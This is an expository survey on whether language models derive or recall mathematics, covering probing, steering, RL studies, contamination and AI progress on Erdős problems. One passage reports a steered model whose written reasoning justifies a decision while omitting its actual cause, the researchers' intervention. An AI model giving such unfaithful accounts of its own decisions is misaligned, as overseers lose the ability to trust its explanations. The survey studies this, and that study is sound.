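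A model's internal activity may also indicate whether it needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of six models just before they began to answer. Given one question that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier identified which needed the tool 89–96% of the time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found a weaker signal. Its classifier for the open model GPT-OSS detected 760 of 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised a false alarm on 225 of 966 that did not. These results show that the network contains information about whether a tool is needed, but the model may not act on it.

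Researchers can change a model's choice of tool in the same way as its decision to call one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a suitable difference in activity switched the call from one tool to the other for 56–78% of the tool pairs tested in eight models.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict this decision before the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, and the reasoning may have changed the decision in some of the others.

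The researchers then pushed the models' activity towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B at first explained correctly that it could not play music. After the intervention, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. As with Claude's account of carrying, the explanation left out the actual cause of the result, which here was the researchers' intervention.

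### From short sums to long proofs

The evidence on short sums suggests that models use both recall and procedure. They recall small facts, such as the last digit of 6 + 9, and combine them using a method fixed during training. This lets them add pairs of numbers they have never seen together. None of this is derivation, because the method is already in the weights before the model gets the question.

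These findings may not even extend to long sums. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose numbers small enough for the answer to fit in a single token, so the models produced it in one step. Both groups expect that models that split numbers into separate digits may need other methods. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work on small networks that add longer numbers by processing the digit positions in parallel. The models in these studies are also much weaker than current ones, and none of the studies explains how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplies 20-digit numbers.

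Some of the mechanisms would be useful in a proof. Claude 3.5 Haiku could hold an intermediate result for later use and plan ahead. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and altering them changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined. A proof also requires choosing between approaches and abandoning those that fail, which can take thousands of tokens, but each graph in their study explains a single token. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

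To trace a long proof, a researcher would have to explain thousands of tokens and then find the few where the main idea first appeared, though that idea might have formed gradually over many tokens. Even a complete trace would show only how the model combined what it had learned. The researcher would still need to search the training data to find out whether it already contained the same combination.

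## Experiments that control the training

Researchers who choose a model's training data themselves do not have to search it to find out which problems the model has seen. They can then test the model on problems that differ from those in a known way. They can also repeat the training with one part changed and see what difference the change makes. Neither is possible with a finished commercial model. Training a large model is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or control only the last stage of training.

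### Multiplication up to a chosen size

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) controlled the last stage of training for GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT models. They assembled about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest being three digits by three digits or four digits by two. They held back a fifth of the problems and trained GPT-3 on the rest.

GPT-3 became nearly perfect on the held-back problems but did much worse on larger numbers. Training it on worked solutions, with every step of long multiplication written out, did not change this. The researchers also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, to see whether GPT-3 would suddenly learn a general method, as Nanda's small network did for modular addition. The extra training cost $50,000 without worked solutions and $40,000 with them, and did not improve its results on larger numbers.

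Dziri and colleagues think that GPT-3 succeeded by matching familiar groups of steps. To work out 7 × 49, a pupil calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. The same steps occur in 7 × 59 and 7 × 89. They counted how often each group of steps in GPT-3's working also occurred in the training problems. Groups from problems it solved correctly occurred significantly more often than groups from problems it got wrong. Such matching goes beyond recalling whole answers, but it isn't a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

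The written steps did not always produce the answer. When GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of its correct answers followed steps that contained at least one error. The researchers suspect that many of these products were in the data from GPT-3's earlier training, which they did not control.

They also argued that errors must accumulate in long calculations, as in the Tower of Hanoi, even if a model sometimes recovers. In a simple version of the argument, a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability c. The chance sₙ that it is correct after n steps is then

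sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. If the model never recovers, this limit is zero. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, about 90% of calculations end correctly, however long they are. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε. That was reasonable for models that rarely checked their work, but reasoning models often find and repair their mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5's correct 20-digit products show that the failure of GPT-3 was not a general limit on language models.

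### How many steps fit into one pass

The design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, sets a firmer limit. Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles five cups, each hiding a different ball, and the task is to find where every ball ends up. A network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and eleven for 2,048. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a long enough list of shuffles needs more rounds than those layers can carry out.

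In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on problems that must be solved step by step, such as tracking the order of items through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, the models needed a very large number of layers or failed. With written steps, a few layers were enough, because the model could write down the new order after each shuffle and continue from there. Deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones took only one layer even without written steps, since a layer can process the whole list at once.

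Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer cannot track shuffles of unlimited length without written steps if it stores numbers to a fixed precision. If the precision can grow with the length of the input, this limit is widely conjectured but unproven. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out that small choices like this can greatly change what a transformer can compute.

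Theorems about what written steps make possible, such as the one about Turing machines, show only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that training may not find them. For example, GPT-3 got larger products wrong even though the written steps gave it room for the calculation.

A tool can replace the written steps and use less text. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that this lets a model solve problems whose written solutions would exceed its token limit. The Python loop for Joe's and Jim's bank accounts has nine lines whether it runs for 53 years or a million, while a model that writes out every balance needs more text for each additional year.

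Because of this limit, a model that answers a long problem of this kind in a single token, without a tool, has probably recalled the answer or found a shortcut.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. To find out, they compare the trained model with its base model, which in most of these studies has only learned to predict text.

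Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Since p is unknown, researchers make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

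Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, its chance is 60% on four-fifths of the problems and zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 32 attempts and can solve more of the problems.

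### Evidence that training only makes models more reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in models of several sizes, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

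| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems when it had many attempts. A trained version could solve 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also tended to give high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training had introduced no new ways of reasoning. Learning from a stronger model did introduce new ones. A version of Qwen trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 did clearly better than its base model at every number of attempts.

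High values of k can reward guessing. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues allowed, would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore removed the problems that the base model could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Of the seven that the base model had solved, five had at least one solution with correct reasoning, one had none, and one was unclear.

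One solution that they present as correct contains two errors that cancel. Each of a town's 900 residents owns candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly two of these things belong to each of 437 residents, and exactly three to each of 234. The task is to find how many residents own all four. The four totals add up to 2,024. Subtracting the extra items, so that every resident counts once, gives

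2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900,

so x = 73. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 805 instead of 437 + 468 = 905. Both numbers were too small by 100, so it still got 73. This may have been luck, or the model may have been working towards an answer it remembered, since the problem was public before Qwen2.5 came out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Some of the base models' advantage in mathematics may come from correct answers with faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning explains the crossing in programming less well, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Wu, Xuan and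 colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that models lost verified solutions to more questions through training than they gained.

### Tasks that the base model never solved

The usual training method helps to explain why new abilities are rare. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

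Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the two correct attempts each score +1.73 and the other six each score −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256 attempts. *BroRL* (2025) therefore uses more attempts per problem. A related project, ProRL, trains for longer, and according to *BroRL* it extended the range of problems that models could solve. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that ProRL trained for thousands of steps, compared with 450 in Yue's experiment. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both results can be right, because training may narrow a model's abilities at first and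 widen them later.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model they tested could not have seen the solutions. In one set of puzzles, the factory had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colours. The open model Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%.

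Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test tape that a factory handled correctly, and after about 100 steps they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about another 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved all of the test puzzles. On a harder set, the model never solved a puzzle, even with partial credit.

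Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the harder ones. Practice with repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but practice with similarly difficult puzzles, in which tapes stood for binary numbers, did not.

Like the modular addition network, the model learned its method during training. Its success shows that reinforcement learning can produce a new procedure, but does not show that the trained model could work one out while answering a question.

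Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of the training. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

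On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue, Chen and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. There was no improvement when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

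Zhang and colleagues think this explains the disagreement. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested models on standard mathematics and programming, which base models have already been trained on extensively, while studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar puzzles. The models still needed some earlier training to transfer their skills to a new setting: they succeeded when simple problems from that setting made up 1% of the original training data, but not when they made up 0.1%. The new ability in this experiment was also modest, since longer problems need the same operations as shorter ones.

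### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Some of the evidence for reinforcement learning is misleading because of the models and tests that researchers used. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Training with correct rewards raised the model's accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, but random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, still raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse in the same experiments.

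One explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of these problems, though completing a question does not prove that it had stored the answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduced a program that generates new arithmetic problems to avoid contamination. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, according to *Checking the Checkers*. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, in which case a higher score could mean more recall.

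Another explanation is that training strengthens Qwen2.5-Math-7B's useful habit of writing its reasoning in the style of computer code. The training method limits how far each update can change a probability, and this limit may favour what the model already tends to write. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found this effect too small to matter and saw gains in other models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that such gains don't require contamination. It trained an early version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It could not have learned any answers from these prompts, so it must already have had most of the ability. Training on random tokens without the instruction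 gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

These findings support the view that much of what reinforcement learning appears to teach is already in the base model. They also weaken part of the evidence for it. Yue, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 96.2% of MATH-500's problems within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning, but some of those solutions may have come from recall.

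### Three kinds of new problem

A new problem may need a known method applied to a larger case, two known methods combined, or a different method. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested these three types of problem separately in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each experiment, and tested it on related problems it had not trained on.

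| Kind of generalisation | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count five-letter words by working through cases | Count words of any length n, for which there is a shortcut |

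In the transformative example, the training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, so the answer is 130. The test problem asks the same about n-letter words made from n − 1 copies each of c, a and b. Counting by cases gets very long as n grows, so it is easier to ignore the limit on copies, which gives 3ⁿ words, and then subtract the three words that repeat one letter n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five-letter words.

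Reinforcement learning helped most with exploratory generalisation. On logic puzzles, the model's accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% after training on the four easiest.

The model often learned two skills separately but could not combine them. Its accuracy on combined problems mostly rose by 6 points or less, and not at all when it had to combine greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at zero. In the one case with a clear gain, of 10 points, the model still used the old method on problems simple enough for it to work. In another case, which involved the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%, apparently because practice with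 one method had made the model less likely to try a better one.

*RL Grokking Recipe*, by several of the same researchers, reported better results for combinations in programming. After training on separate simulations of bouncing balls, Qwen3-4B solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, such as moving containers and gravity. The researchers think combining features was easier in programming because a programmer can often join two pieces of code, while combining two mathematical methods may need a new idea. Accuracy stayed near zero when the problem needed a different approach.

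### Learning to combine skills

Later experiments suggest that models need some practice at combining problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If a model's earlier training had included chains of two, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model made no progress on the longer chains, although it could solve each part separately. According to the paper, an earlier experiment found the opposite.

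*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems in the same way. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

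The structure of a combination also affects how easily a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for instance, (6 − 2) × (3 + 4) makes 28 and 6 − (4 − (3 − 2)) makes 3. Models learned balanced expressions like the first before deeply nested ones, and had persistent trouble with nesting on the right. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to write "6 −" before it has worked out what to subtract.

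Training before reinforcement learning can also help with *OMEGA*'s unfamiliar problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 50,000 correct solutions each, one on varied solutions and the other on similar ones, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The version trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% of the test problems within 64 attempts, while the other solved 39.4%. Part of the benefit may come from seeing more methods, which leaves fewer for the model to discover. Both versions also practised on some problems of the unfamiliar kinds, so this test was easier than the original.

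*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 of *OMEGA*'s transformative problems and found that the base model could already solve 42. No version of the model solved 34 others, even with 32 attempts at each. That left only about 24 problems that could show whether reinforcement learning had helped. The 34 failures may be due to the model's size; the study did not test larger models on those problems.

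## Erdős problems: solutions found in the literature and new proofs

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

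"Open" on this website means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem. Some solutions are in papers that never mention Erdős. Two mathematicians solved problem 1089 in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. When a model solves an "open" problem, it may have looked up a published solution, recalled one from its training data or found a new proof. The organisers of First Proof knew that the solutions to their problems were unpublished, but with Erdős's problems, people often learn only afterwards whether a solution had already been published. This makes the list a natural experiment on where models' answers come from.

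### The announcement of October 2025

In the autumn of 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT one of the open problems, and it returned a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, as Scientific American reports.

Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, as Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing'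 math*.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, objected that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Olson is right that the answers came from lookup, so they don't show whether GPT-5 could have proved the results. But the model had supplied references, so the charge of passing the answers off as its own fits Weil's post better than the model.

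The searches were still useful because when a problem was listed as open, at least one professional mathematician had usually searched the internet for a solution without finding it. Keyword searches often fail because an old paper may state the same fact in the vocabulary of another field. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, credit the model with searching by concept instead of by wording. That takes some ability to recognise when differently worded statements are equivalent, which is a mathematical skill, though it falls well short of finding a proof.

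### Searches and new results with GPT-5

Bubeck and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, published their report a month after Weil's post. They put Sawhney and Sellke's literature searches in one chapter and the pair's new work on Erdős problems in another. They present four new mathematical results in all, which they call modest in scope.

One of its experiments tested whether GPT-5 Pro could improve a theorem without finding the improved version. The theorem is about gradient descent, a method for minimising a function f by repeatedly moving downhill:

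xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ).

Here η is the step size. For a bowl-shaped function f whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, the problem is to find how large η can be while guaranteeing that each decrease in f is no larger than the one before. The first version of a 2025 paper proved that any η up to 1/L works and that values above 1.75/L can fail. The second version proved that any η up to 1.75/L works.

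Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for a better bound. If Dₖ is the decrease in f at step k and Δₖ is the change in slope, GPT-5 Pro combined standard inequalities to show that

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) × |Δₖ|².

The right-hand side is nonnegative when η ≤ 1.5/L, so the theorem holds up to that value, which closes two thirds of the gap. Bubeck estimated that most experts would have needed a few days, though some could have done it in hours.

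The result counts as a small derivation by the definition used here, and the shortfall is good evidence that the model worked it out. A model that had retrieved the second version would presumably have given 1.75/L. The paper was also too recent to be in the training data, Bubeck found no web search in the record of the model's reasoning, and its proof differed from the published one.

Another experiment, by the physicist Alex Lupsasca, is harder to interpret. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and the model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. It then solved the simpler equation for flat space. When Lupsasca repeated the original question in the same conversation, it gave the correct symmetries. He thinks the answer was too structured for a lucky guess, but suggests that the easier problem may have primed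 the model to retrieve something.

### The public record of AI contributions

Terence Tao started a public wiki that records how AI has contributed to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the counts for mid-2026, with two slightly different figures for each category. The table uses the lower figure.

| Category | What it contains | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human help, and no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
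| AI alongside literature | Little human help, but comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Little human help, with comparable earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human help | 116 |
| Literature search | AI used to look for earlier work | 77 |

In January 2026 Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, which reproduces a TechCrunch article. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped get about 100 problems reclassified as solved since October, mostly through literature searches. In the 20 months before September 2025, when AI played little part, 111 problems changed status.

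An entry counts as standalone only as long as nobody finds comparable earlier work, so it can be reclassified later. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that Barreto and Liam Price had obtained from a model. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

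Erdős problem 281 involves an infinite list of divisors, with one remainder chosen for each. A number is covered if it leaves the chosen remainder for at least one divisor. Suppose that almost every whole number is covered, whatever remainders are chosen. The question is whether some finite part of the list is enough to leave less than 1% of numbers uncovered, or less than any other given positive share, for every choice of remainders. GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 that it is.

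A contributor then noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems. Rogers had proved that a finite list of divisors leaves the most numbers uncovered when every remainder is zero. For the divisors 2 and 4, remainders of zero leave half of all numbers uncovered, while remainders 0 and 1 leave only a quarter. It is therefore enough to consider remainders of zero, a case Erdős and Harold Davenport had dealt with in 1936. Tao moved the entry to the category for solutions with comparable literature, though GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was quite different from the old one. Rogers' theorem was so obscure that the model may never have encountered it.

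The solution to Problem 728 is still considered new, with qualifications. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January, and a search for earlier solutions found none. Tao called it a milestone but added that people had located similar results with similar proofs. Carl Pomerance then showed that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. The original wording had allowed trivial solutions. If n = a, for instance, the two products are equal and a + b − n is just b, which can be any number. This may be one reason nobody had worked on the problem seriously.

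### Problem 397 and Noam Elkies's post

Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients, B(n) = (2n)!/(n!)², which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. The question is whether there are only finitely many pairs of equal products of these numbers in which no coefficient appears twice.

In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, gave the problem to ChatGPT, which produced a solution in 15 minutes. While working, the model found a 2013 post by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies on the website MathOverflow, which answered a similar question. ChatGPT's own solution was a formula. For any whole number a from 2 upwards, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

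B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1).

For example, when a = 2, c is 49 and the formula becomes 6 × 924 × B(49) = 20 × 70 × B(50). Every a gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

The proof needs only the ratio between neighbouring coefficients,

B(n + 1)/B(n) = 4 − 2/(n + 1).

Moving all the terms that contain a to one side of the formula leaves

4 − 1/(2a + 1)² = 4 − 2/(c + 1),

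which is true exactly when c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)², and that gives the stated value of c.

According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, Elkies's construction also produces solutions, but it is unclear whether it produces infinitely many. ChatGPT's answer was therefore more complete, and it used a different argument. This suggests that the model looked up a related result and then did something new.

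But the formula had another possible source. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia had found the same formula in December 2025. People later discovered that the problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues checked that Aletheia had not taken its solution directly from the literature, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

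The two systems may have arrived at the same formula because both had learned it from the same source. They could also have found it separately, since c follows from a line of algebra once someone thinks of comparing B(2a + 2)/B(2a) with B(a + 1)/B(a). The evidence does not settle whether either model recalled the formula, which can no longer count as new mathematics.

### The unit-distance conjecture

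In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if there are n points in the plane. He eventually offered $500 for settling his main conjecture about it. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by choosing a longer distance within the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance was 1.

For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Allowing for order and for plus and minus signs, there are 16 ways to move from one grid point to another at a distance of √65. In a large grid nearly every point has 16 partners at that distance, which makes about 8n pairs. Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of directions to 32. But the distance grows too, so the grid has to be larger. The best balance gives about

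n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better than an exponent that tends to 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

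*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof. Erdős's grid points can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system, called the Gaussian integers, 65 has many factorisations because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Erdős used more and more primes within this one system, whereas the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems.

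In the simplified proof, each number in such a system has f complex coordinates, and a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. The number of ways to choose factors from each pair grows exponentially with f. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number, but enough do to produce exponentially many numbers with length 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to a point moves it exactly one unit in each coordinate.

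The construction then takes a set of points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed bound and plots only one coordinate, which puts the points in the plane. There are at most Bᶠ points, where B here is a constant. After allowing for moves that leave the set, the number of unit distances is at least ½(wB)ᶠ, for some fixed w greater than 1. If N is the number of points, this is at least

½ N^(1 + δ), with δ = log w / log B.

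For example, if w were 2 and B were 1,000, δ would be 0.1. Both quantities grow exponentially with f, so the gain does not shrink as the set gets larger. The constants in the simplified proof give a much smaller δ, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but this is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

### Known ideas and new ones in the disproof

The construction works only if there are infinitely many suitable number systems in which 101 keeps splitting without the points becoming too thinly spread. This part was not new, since Golod and Shafarevich developed the theory behind such systems in the 1960s and later mathematicians proved stronger results about how primes split in them. Other researchers had used the systems to design codes and pack spheres. The step that turns combinations of factors into numbers of length 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

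The new idea was to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane. Sawin explains why specialists might have dismissed this. The natural generalisation is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other system and keep adding primes, but this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one chooses, and the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the number of coordinates, but he found the idea daunting and made no progress.

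The specialists disagreed about how much originality this took. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have ingenious ideas of their own. Melanie Matchett Wood thought a group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one with similar effort, but saw no reason anyone would have assembled such a group. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, but the model spent most of its reasoning trying to disprove it.

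Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that this list was fairly short and that the 2010s proof of Erdős's related distinct-distances conjecture would need a longer one. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field.

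The model received none of these hints. Its proof counts here as a derivation because the literature contained many of the parts but not their combination. The model probably recalled or looked up some of those parts. Victor Wang thinks its chain of thought suggests it used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon built on the new idea, using related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

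### Judging whether a proof is new

The search for earlier work can take longer than checking the proof. Feng and colleagues found it the most laborious part of their project, and it reduced their count of new solutions from nine to five. Proofs checked in Lean and problems from curated lists need the same search. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped one after a review found its answer in the literature.

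When a search finds related work, the arguments have to be compared, because a known formula can still lead to a new proof. This happened with Problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Price obtained a solution from ChatGPT in April 2026. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with much the same moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related fields but that nobody had applied to this kind of question.

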